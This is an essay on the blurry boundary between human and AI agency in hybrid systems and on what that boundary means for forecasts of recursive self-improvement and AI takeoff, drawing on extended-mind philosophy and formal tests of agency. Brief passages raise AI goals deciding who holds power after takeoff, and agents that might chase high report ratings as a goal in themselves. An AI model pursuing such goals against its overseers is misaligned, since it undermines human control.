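# The boundary between human and AI agency in hybrid systems, and what it means for AI takeoff

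## Human-AI hybrids and claims about takeoff

A human-AI hybrid system is one or more people and one or more AI systems working together to produce results that neither would produce in the same way alone. A radiologist who reads scans alongside a detection program is a small example, and a software company whose engineers direct coding agents is a large one. It is often unclear where the person's agency stops and the machine's begins. Many forecasts about advanced AI assume that AI will improve itself, but people still take part in improving it, so these forecasts depend on where that boundary is drawn. Two observers who agree about every event in the coming years will still describe those years quite differently if one counts this work as human and the other counts it as the machine's.

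### Agents, augmentation and automation

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can usefully explain by its goals and by how it adapts its actions to reach them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the environment, directing effort at goals, attaching expected values to the available actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout, periodically checks for dust and switches itself on has a modest amount, as does a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place on the reef to settle.

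Independence is only one of the seven dimensions, so a system can take its goals from someone else and still be an agent, as most present AI agents do. Chai and Railton also allow that an organised group of agents can be an agent in its own right. A company, its employees and its software may therefore all be agents at once, and it is not automatically clear which of them did something.

AI engineers use the word "agent" more narrowly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that observes its surroundings (files, tool output), picks an action, and repeats until it meets some stopping condition. Under this definition, a model that answers a single prompt is not an agent, but it becomes one when it runs in a loop with tools and memory.

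Augmentation means using a machine to make a person more capable at a task the person still does. Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. An accountant who uses a spreadsheet still does the accounts, but a program that calculates wages and pays them has taken over the task. The same machine can be used in both ways. A language model augments a lawyer who uses its suggestions to draft a contract, and it automates drafting for a lawyer who only signs the result. Which term applies also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Automating a literature search augments the scientist, because the search is only one part of the research.

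*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) quotes the established definition of "hybrid intelligence", which requires that people and machines achieve better results together than either could separately, and that they keep learning from each other. The looser definition above requires neither, because the question of whose work it is still arises when a team does worse than its AI would alone.

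### Explosion, takeoff and self-improvement

An intelligence explosion is a period in which progress accelerates because more capable AI systems speed up the making of still more capable ones. For example, a model might help its makers finish the next model in nine months instead of twelve, and that model might cut the following round to six. Feedback alone does not guarantee acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where a gain in AI's research ability adds more to future research productivity than the growing difficulty of research takes away. This threshold does not correspond to a particular level of intelligence. If each generation of AI makes research 10 per cent more productive but the next improvement is 20 per cent harder to find, progress slows despite the feedback.

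Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. People describe a takeoff by its speed (it might take weeks or decades) and by its outcome, chiefly who or what holds power afterwards. It could happen through an intelligence explosion, for example, or through forty years of steady investment. Authors do not always distinguish takeoff from an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far beyond humanity as a whole.

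Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. For example, a model finds a way to make training cheaper, its developers spend the savings on training a better model, and the better model finds further savings. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a similarly broad definition, AI facilitating its own research and development, and adds in a footnote that "self" has only a structural meaning, with no philosophical implications. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses a narrower definition, which requires the research process to be applied to itself. Agents that only make training more efficient don't meet it, because they don't make research itself more efficient.

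Neither definition specifies how much human help a system can receive and still count as improving itself. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI, sort them partly by loop closure, the degree to which the cycle of improvement runs without human work or judgement. The range runs from systems in which a person reviews every change to systems that generate, check and apply their own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers describe systems in between, where an automatic signal such as a test suite selects the improvements and people audit the outcome. Saying that a system "improves itself" therefore does not imply that people are no longer involved.

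### Two traditions

The idea of machines that surpass their makers goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with a small lizard's latent intelligence, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and one with the baby Newton's for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that point science would develop explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

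*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) makes the argument that people still cite. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In this argument, people build only the first ultraintelligent machine, and ultraintelligent machines design all the later ones.

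Good did notice a boundary problem among machines, remarking in the 1962 essay that if several communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

The other tradition starts from the person. In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He admitted that this was a sample of one. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed giving this work to computers. People would set the goals and criteria, formulate the hypotheses and evaluate the results, and machines would do the routine work between decisions.

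Licklider distinguished this partnership from two arrangements that already existed. In the "mechanically extended man", the operator supplies the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends the operator's arm or eye. In the "humanly extended machine", designers have aimed at full automation and fallen short, and the people who remain do whatever the machine cannot, "more to help than to be helped". In symbiosis, Licklider expected the contributions of person and machine to blend so completely in many operations that nobody could separate them neatly. He also expected the partnership to be temporary. He was willing to concede the distant future to machines alone, and said the period of joint work before then might last 10 years or 500.

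The engineer Douglas Engelbart turned the idea into a research programme. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an architect working at a three-foot screen with a computer "clerk". The architect tries out layouts and moves walls, while the clerk draws the hillside, looks up materials and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart attributed the greater intelligence to the whole system of a trained human with language, tools and methods, rather than to the architect or the clerk. He thought such systems had been developing for centuries.

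He also planned a feedback loop, pursuing the quickest gains first and using the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He wanted the first prototype to help with computer programming, the skill needed to build its successors. This is recursive improvement that includes a person, and it was published three years before Good's better-known argument. Both traditions therefore accept that improvements can lead to further improvements, but they differ over what does the improving.

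In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older models of the world stop working. He listed four ways to reach it: computers could "wake up", large networks could wake up together with their users, interfaces could become so intimate that one might reasonably call the users superhuman, or biology could improve the human brain. The network and interface routes are human-AI hybrids. Vinge called them "intelligence amplification" and thought they were probably much easier than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He had hoped they would also be clearly safer, but concluded that he could not say so. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than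 one that evolved through deadly competition.

Vinge contrasted the two routes but expected advances on either to help the other. In an organisation where people direct AI agents that build better AI agents, the work is hard to assign to either route.

### One laboratory, two descriptions

Suppose an AI company runs a laboratory with 100 researchers and several thousand AI agents, all copies of its latest model. The researchers choose the questions and accept or reject the results, and the agents do nearly everything in between. A researcher asks whether a different mix of training data would make the next model better at long tasks. A team of agents reads the literature, proposes a dozen mixtures, writes the code, trains small test models, drops the mixtures that fail and returns a report with a recommendation. The researcher asks for one more control experiment, reads the result and accepts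 the recommendation. The company trains its next model on the new mixture, and copies of that model replace the agents that found the mixture.

The example is only slightly simplified. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* reports that agents can already take a project from idea to finished paper, and Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that its model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The agents in the laboratory also do more than Licklider envisioned for computers, since they come up with most of the hypotheses.

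One can describe this laboratory as humans with better tools, where the researchers still do research but no longer do the clerical work that used to fill Licklider's days. The takeoff claims that go with this description are fairly mild. Progress speeds up, perhaps a great deal, but it is still limited by how fast people can pose questions and judge answers, and the same people remain in charge of the laboratory. The most obvious dangers come from people, such as a company or government with far too much power.

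One can also describe it as AI improving AI with human helpers. A model did the research that produced a better model, and the better model has now taken over the research. The 100 people do the steps that the company has not yet automated, like the staff of a humanly extended machine. Someone who sees the laboratory this way will say that recursive self-improvement has begun, and perhaps that the laboratory has passed what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the crossover, after which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. They will expect a jump in speed once the last human step is automated, and will ask what the AI's goals are, because on this view those goals determine who ends up in power.

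Both descriptions fit the same payroll and computer logs, but neither is enough to support a forecast. Although people choose the questions this year, progress may not depend on that next year, and agents that do most of the work may still be unable to do the rest.

Both descriptions can appear in the same text. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman, the head of OpenAI, described AI as a tool when he wrote that existing tools "will help us" find scientific insights and build better AI systems. He then granted that this differs from an AI updating its own code autonomously, but still called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement." Fortune (2025) took him to mean that researchers use AI to develop more capable AI. The word "larval" also suggests an early stage that will grow into the full process, and people disagree about whether it will.

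Others do not separate the human and AI parts of a hybrid. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call mixed teams "centaurs", composite actors that are neither purely human nor purely machine. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new forms of social organisation, and they expect the next to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents. On their view, the single machine that bootstraps itself may never exist, and in a sense the explosion is already here. Much of this follows from defining the system broadly. If the system is the whole society of people and agents, then people are part of any intelligence explosion. That leaves open how much people still do or decide within it, and Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds involved to be non-biological.

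### Three criteria for drawing the line

Under the identity criterion, an AI belongs to the human side if it is part of the person's mind or self. Under the control criterion, the agency belongs to whoever decides, and could change, what the hybrid does. Under the contribution criterion, the agency belongs to whichever part causes most of the result.

The choice of criterion hardly matters for Engelbart's architect. He directs the clerk minute by minute, the design is his, and the clerk is at most an extension of his own thinking, so the building is his work by all three criteria. For the laboratory, the criteria give different results. It is a human enterprise by the control criterion, at least formally, because its researchers can reject any result and stop any project. It looks like an AI enterprise by the contribution criterion, if one measures contribution by the amount of work. By the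 identity criterion, the researchers have little claim to the agents' share of the work, because several thousand agents, most of which no researcher has dealt with directly, are hardly part of anyone's mind. A personal assistant that has held one researcher's notes and plans for years might be a closer case. People who call the laboratory "humans with better tools" are probably thinking of control, while those who call it "AI improving AI" are probably thinking of contribution.

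## When an AI tool counts as part of the person

Applying the identity criterion requires an account of where a person's mind stops. Most of the debate starts from *The extended mind*, in which the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a mind can include objects outside the body.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or with a button, which takes about 300, including the time to select it. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would call the implant's rotations part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job outside the skull, and dismissing it for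 being outside would assume the answer. This reasoning leads to what philosophers call the parity principle: a process that would clearly count as thinking if it happened in someone's head is part of that person's thinking wherever it happens.

The better-known example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even though nothing inside his head would have been different. We explain Inga's walk by her belief about the address,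 without adding a belief about her memory. Saying that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook would add such a step to every explanation of what he does.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts what he reads automatically, and the information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They were unsure whether belief requires past acceptance, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing, and Clark's later list leaves it out. They also thought some borderline cases have no definite answer.

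### From a notebook to an overnight agent

| | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search engine | For many people | Yes, while online | Seldom | No |
| AI assistant with a long memory | For heavy users | Yes, until the provider changes it | Depends on the user | Only for what the user told it |
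| Agent working unattended overnight | No, only for chosen tasks | To the report, often not to the reasoning | Unwise | No |

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of their criteria for being part of a person's mind, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Reliance and skill have since become ordinary, but search engines still fall short on trust because a page of ranked links invites comparison. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) point out in *Position* that a conversational assistant merges searching, weighing and summarising into a single answer, which people find easier to accept unchecked. In this respect, an assistant is closer to Otto's notebook than a search engine is.

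Closer integration with an AI tool is not obviously better. Language models tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right, so a sensible user checks their answers. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, this implies that an assistant may be part of a gullible user's mind but only a tool for a careful user. Margondai and colleagues prefer the idea of "AI extenders", which Hernández-Orallo and Vold introduced in 2019 and which doesn't require users to accept a tool's output automatically.

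A less drastic fix is to apply the test separately to each kind of content the assistant returns. The assistant can pass when it returns a note that a researcher dictated last spring, because she has about as much reason to doubt the note as Otto has to doubt his notebook. It can still fail when it offers an opinion about the note, because the opinion is new to her.

The overnight agent fits Clark and Chalmers's list of features least well. Suppose the researcher asks it at six in the evening why a training run failed, and reads its report at eight the next morning. If the agent found the answer at midnight, she can hardly be said to have believed it from then on. The parity principle gives more reason to count the agent's work as hers. If part of her brain had worked on the problem while she slept and she had woken up with the answer, people would say that she had solved it, and Clark and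 Chalmers do not require thinking to be conscious. They wrote their list for standing beliefs, so perhaps only the principle applies to a process like the agent's.

The comparison with sleep is strained, though. Overnight the agent read logs, ran tests and dropped several explanations, for reasons that were not the researcher's and that she may never read. If a region of her brain did all that and could then defend its choices in conversation, we would start to suspect there were two thinkers in her head.

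### Coupled to a mind, or part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that an object is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. Their example is a pencil, which doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, a nerve drives a muscle without being part of the muscle. They argue that to show the notebook is part of Otto's mind, one has to examine whether what goes on in the notebook is thinking.

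One proposal is that thinking has two marks. The first is non-derived content, meaning states that stand for something without anybody having agreed that they should, whereas ink on paper has its meaning by convention. The second is particular kinds of causal process, such as those behind the known regularities of human memory. On the evidence so far, these processes occur only in brains.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that the joke works just as well on a neuron, since no single neuron thinks either, and that a neuron belongs to a mind because of the system it is in. He also argued that some thoughts, such as a Venn diagram pictured in the mind's eye, have conventional content, and that one science of storing, transforming and retrieving information might turn out to cover both Otto's brain and his notebook. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention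 fixes what circles on paper mean but not how a mental picture of them gets its meaning, and that the mere possibility of such a science is not evidence. Clark is right that the notebook need not think to be part of a thinker, but that leaves open whether Otto and the notebook together make up one thinker.

AI has changed this argument without helping either side much. Adams and Aizawa cited as evidence that brains and devices process information differently the fact that brains could use language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while consumer electronics could not. AI systems now do all three, though perhaps by different means than brains, so the conclusion could still be right but needs new evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) argues that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation, which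 suggests that their content may not all be derived. But non-derived content would not be enough to make an AI system's thoughts part of its user's mind, since a colleague's thoughts have it too and are not part of ours. As AI systems come to look more like thinkers, the objection that they do not think becomes weaker, but it also becomes easier to suspect that their thoughts are their own rather than the user's.

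In 2004, the philosopher Robert Rupert proposed an alternative, the embedded view, in which thinking goes on inside the organism but depends heavily, and often in surprising ways, on props outside it. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that extended-mind theorists hold that some things in the environment are literally parts of the mind, while embedded theorists deny it. Both expect Otto to get lost without his notebook. Rupert argued that the embedded view explains the same observations with less change to existing ideas about the mind. He also argued that notebooks lack the quirks of human memory, such as people's better recall of words they came up with themselves.

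*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes "second wave" supporters of the extended mind, who reply that a tool can extend a mind by complementing the brain rather than resembling it, as long as the joint process would not be the same without the tool. This view suits AI, which is most useful where it differs from its user. But it also counts nearly every tool that matters as part of the mind, so that "part of the mind" means little more than "important to it". For a researcher who switches models several times a year, the embedded description seems safer, because she remains when the models change.

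### Hygiene and mutual regulation

Clark applied the thesis to generative AI in a 2025 article in *Nature Communications*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, and he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading the thinker. *Doom Researching* distinguishes between having AI retrieve a reference, letting it summarise literature the researcher hasn't read, and letting it decide which questions matter. In an interview that Downes quotes, Clark said he expected people to get used to extending their minds with more personalised AI, provided the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

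Hygiene can be compatible with automatic endorsement, even though it calls for scrutiny, if a person scrutinizes a tool when adopting it and deciding what to use it for, and trusts it afterwards. Otto presumably took care when he wrote the address down. This approach works less well for a model that its provider can update without notice.

Gutoreva and colleagues count an AI as part of the self when, as well as trust, there is mutual regulation between person and AI. The person sets goals and makes value judgements, the AI contributes pattern recognition and rapid inference, and each constrains the other. They suggest measuring this bond by how well each side's decisions predict the other's over repeated interactions, or by how far the person's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. The second measure is useful alongside the first, because someone who copied every suggestion would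 score very high on the first without regulating anything.

They acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework directly, and that claims based on chatbots may not carry over to agents that work for long periods. This is a serious gap, because they also argue that mutual regulation is necessary precisely because ordinary supervision fails with such agents. The overnight agent works while the researcher is asleep, so nobody is regulating it during that time.

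### An outside part with goals of its own

Unlike Otto's notebook, an AI agent can have goals and can tell its user that he is wrong. That counts in its favour on the mutual-regulation view, since constraint requires some disagreement, but against it if automatic endorsement is required. Disagreement alone should not rule the agent out, because people overrule their own cravings and second thoughts every day. Clark and Chalmers even allow one person to be part of another's mind. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner may hold beliefs for the other, and a waiter may store a regular customer's beliefs about favourite dishes. But the waiter is still a separate agent with his own plans. If something can be part of one person's mind and also an agent in its own right, the identity criterion no longer settles whose action it was when the two act together.

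It can also be unclear which part extends which. Smart, Clowes and Clark (*ChatGPT, extended*, 2025) built a chatbot called Digital Andy by connecting a language model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. A separate app takes the user's question, searches the store and passes what it finds to the model. Otto opens his own notebook, but this model only receives what the app sends it, so one could equally say that the model extends the app. Smart, the lead author, concluded that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, though the three did not all agree. This difficulty does not arise with newer agents, which decide for themselves when to search or use a tool.

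If an AI agent working overnight stops to ask a researcher which dataset she trusts, the agent is using her as an outside resource. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* calls this "human-extended machine cognition" and contrasts it with Clark's view that the organism stays at the centre of an extended mind. It quotes Clark's description of the organism as the core and "currently the most active element", but in this example the researcher is no longer the most active part of the system.

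The person's own goals may also shift. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtended" for cases where generative AI takes part in drawing or writing in a way that falls between extending a person's intention and helping to form it. If the AI suggested the plan that the researcher now sincerely holds, her holding it is weaker evidence about who is directing the work.

An AI tool usually comes from a company, which may design it to keep people using it, whereas nobody designed Otto's notebook to keep him reading it. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) treats language models as part of extended human agency but also reports critics who find such accounts too harmonious. Slaby writes of "mind invasion", in which technology shapes people's habits and feelings from outside, sometimes for an institution's benefit. Haraldsen argues that companies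 design many digital tools for purposes that conflict with their users' own.

The company can also take the tool away. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, and that many protested at losing something that mattered to them. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. One could also conclude that a tool that somebody else can switch off was never part of the user. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes maintainability as a further condition for extension. If this requires users to be able to keep the tool working themselves, few commercial assistants would meet it.

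### Moving a mind into machines step by step

In all these cases the person keeps her own thinking and adds to it. But suppose the researcher hands over her thinking piece by piece: first her notes and calendar, then drafting, then the judgement of which results matter, and finally, through implants or devices not yet invented, most of the rest. No single day stands out as the day she stopped being the thinker.

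Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is the usual starting point. Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever causes them. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. It is strong when the number of links is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in an ordinary life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so it can persist even when few direct links remain. If 95 per cent of the researcher's links survive each month, every month is strongly connected to the next and continuity holds throughout, but after five years only about 5 per cent of the original links remain (0.95 to the power of 60). Parfit would say that, beyond the degrees of continuity and connectedness, there may be no further fact about whether this is still "really"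 her.

David Chalmers considered a similar process in a 2010 paper on the singularity. He thought that people who wanted to match the speed of superintelligent machines would probably have to give up their biological brains in the long run. In his example, surgeons replace 1 per cent of a brain each month with circuits that work just as the old tissue did. It is hard to believe that the person dies in any particular month, or that consciousness fades while behaviour stays the same, so Chalmers was reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He was less sure about a copy made all at once, because the original might still exist alongside it.

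Chalmers's argument depends on the replacement parts doing what the old ones did. A researcher who hands her judgement to an AI gets different judgement, perhaps much better, so the argument does not apply to her without further support.

Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), doubts even the careful version. If a person is just a pattern of information, two copies of the pattern would both be that person, and one person cannot be two. If a person is more than a pattern, preserving the pattern may not be enough to preserve the person. We also don't know whether chips can support consciousness. Someone who enhances herself could therefore cease to exist and leave behind a successor that sincerely claims to be her. An observer could not tell from the successor's behavior whether the original person had survived, and forecasters have little other evidence.

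### Brain-computer interfaces

On Clark and Chalmers's view, an implant matters less than one would expect in making an AI part of a person. They imagine a woman, Lucy, whose memory has only a slow link to the rest of her brain, and say she still believes what she can retrieve without great trouble. Something can therefore be part of a mind without a fast link. A fast link could still make the combined system more capable, a possibility Nick Bostrom considered in *Superintelligence* (2014).

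Bostrom expected little from brain implants. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and healthy people can get most of the benefits from a screen and a keyboard. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large visual cortex interprets them. The bottleneck is how quickly people can make sense of information, and a faster connection would not change that. Brains also don't store knowledge in a common format, so one cannot simply copy a skill from one brain to another.

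Research published in 2025 mostly supports him. Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people with severe speech impairments only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. This could greatly help people who cannot speak, but speech is already a better output channel for everyone else.

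Lee and colleagues paired a cap that reads brain signals through the scalp with an AI "copilot" that predicts what the user intends to do. With the copilot, a participant with paralysis did 3.9 times as well at moving a cursor, and used a robotic arm for a task that was impossible without the copilot. The gain came from software outside the head. In 2026 Gutoreva and colleagues cited interfaces that track brain states and help people regulate their attention as working examples of mutual regulation. These interfaces may be good candidates for becoming part of a person, but better concentration is far less than superintelligence. Surgery may well become safer, which would weaken Bostrom's medical objection but not his point about the brain's own speed.

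### Would an explosion be human self-improvement?

If a laboratory's AI counts as part of its researchers, an intelligence explosion there would be a case of people making themselves more intelligent, much as Engelbart hoped. *GPT is all you need* describes a similar idea, "Hybrid AGI", a general intelligence made up of people and AI agents in continuous partnership. On that definition, artificial general intelligence could arrive years before any machine is generally intelligent on its own. Changing the definition would not make anything in the laboratory happen earlier.

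Two forecasters who agree on how many agents the laboratory runs, how often a researcher has to step in and how long she takes will also predict the same pace, whether or not they call the agents part of her. The facts that determine whether an AI is part of a person do matter, and they weigh against seeing a fast intelligence explosion as human self-improvement. If an AI is part of someone in the way that Otto's notebook is part of him, the person consults it constantly, so the pair can go only as fast as the person reads and decides. The AI most likely to drive a fast takeoff works unattended on material that nobody has read, so it is a poor candidate for being part of anybody. Gradual replacement is the exception, because people who had already moved into machines could keep up, but it would require technology far beyond the interfaces of 2025.

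We can also ask whether the people have improved. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes switching the AI off from time to time and dividing the change in the person's unaided score by the time between tests. A researcher who falls from 70 points to 64 in a year has a drift of minus 6, even if she scores 90 with her assistant. Margondai and colleagues cite a possible real case of such a decline. After experienced endoscopists had routinely used AI for a period, their detection rate for adenomas, a kind of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent in colonoscopies done without it. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so it is weak evidence of lost skill.

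Clark and Chalmers could object to the test. On their view, taking away Otto's notebook is like taking away part of his brain, and nobody measures Inga's intelligence with part of her brain missing. But whether or not the unaided score measures the whole person, it predicts how well the researchers could cope without the AI, during an outage or if they had to shut it down because it had started to misbehave.

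Calling the researcher and her AI one person does not determine which of them prevails when they disagree, but it may indirectly affect who ends up in power, because people act on their beliefs about what belongs to them. The users who protested the loss of GPT-4o were defending something they had come to value. If hundreds of millions of people came to regard an AI as part of themselves, a government that wanted to pause or withdraw it would face much stronger resistance, and perhaps claims of personal injury in court. This would be true even if the philosophers who deny that minds extend are right.

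## Where one agent ends and another begins

An AI system that is not part of its user's mind may still act with the user as one agent, much as two people can run one business. They may also be two separate agents, or two of many agents within a larger one. Counting the agents requires a test of agency that works for people, machines and combinations of the two.

### Explaining behaviour by goals

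Most formal tests start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how we predict what things will do. We can use physics, as with a falling stone (the physical stance), or rely on what something was built for, as with an alarm clock (the design stance). We can also treat it as though it had beliefs and desires, and ask what it would then be rational to do (the intentional stance). For Dennett, anything we can predict well and in detail by the intentional stance is an agent. A chess program qualifies because "it wants to protect its queen" predicts its next move much better than a diagram of its circuits does. The stance works at any scale, so we can take it towards a researcher, one of her AI agents, or the company that employs her and runs the agents.

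Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A "device" description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" description is a goal that the system pursues more or less competently. Let M_d be the probability that device descriptions give to the observed behaviour, averaged over many such descriptions, and let M_g be the same for agent descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives:

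P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

If the agent descriptions give the behaviour a probability of 0.03 and the device descriptions give it 0.01, the system is an agent with probability 0.75. A stone scores low, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo scores high, because a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

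The result depends on the observer, who supplies the starting probabilities and may be better at one kind of explanation than the other. More importantly for hybrids, Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system", so someone has to draw the boundary first. One could run the calculation separately on the researcher, her agents and the whole laboratory, but all three might score high.

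### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock that exactly fits a pipe could look like an agent whose goal is to stop the water, but it fails this test because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. More formally, let π(m) be the policy a system adopts when it knows that mechanism m connects its actions to their results. The system is an agent if π(m) differs from π(m′) for some other mechanism m′. The difference must also disappear when the system's actions have no effects, since otherwise the system might be adapting for some unrelated reason.

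Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left. The same method can distinguish goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese.

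Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, so the room gets colder. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

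A person using the thermostat would switch it off when she noticed the cold, so the pair passes the test too. But she would also pass alone, and if we hold her choices fixed, the thermostat keeps operating as before. Almost any system that contains an agent with some influence over the rest will pass. So passing the test doesn't show that the person and thermostat form a joint agent, and we have to test the parts as well.

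In the laboratory of 100 researchers and several thousand AI agents, both the researchers and the AI agents adapt, which was not true of both the person and the thermostat. Suppose that small test models stop being a good guide to how the full-sized model will behave, so the data mixture that wins the tests no longer produces the best product. A researcher who learned of this would stop accepting recommendations based on small tests. The AI agents, if told, would run larger tests or look for other evidence, even if the researchers' choices stayed fixed.

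Kenton and colleagues count agents by grouping decisions according to the goals they serve. The number of agents in the laboratory therefore depends on what goals its AI agents have. Suppose the company trained them to write reports that researchers rate highly, and now tells them that ratings no longer influence which mixture it uses. If they keep adapting to whatever earns high ratings, the ratings are a goal in themselves, and the AI agents count as separate from a researcher who wants a better model. If they ignore the ratings and look for other ways to improve the next model, they share her goal, and everyone counts as a single agent.

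Kenton and colleagues regard it as an error to merge two agents that share a goal. Their method does this in one of their own examples, where a person and a robot both want to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those are. The method assigns all the decisions to one agent, which they hope to correct in later work. Two parents who both want their child to be happy are still two people. Treating the laboratory as one agent might do little harm in a forecast of what it will aim at, if the goals really are the same. It would hide something important in a forecast of the laboratory's speed, because the humans have to stop to sleep.

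The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model is. In a common method of training AI, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they model both parts, and one when they leave out the variables in between, and they accept both descriptions as accurate. But a modeller who treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a mechanism would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its surroundings.

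### Agency relative to a frame

Like the number of agents, agency itself may depend on which variables we include. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They take four conditions for agency from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to reach them. They argue that each condition holds only relative to a choice the observer makes.

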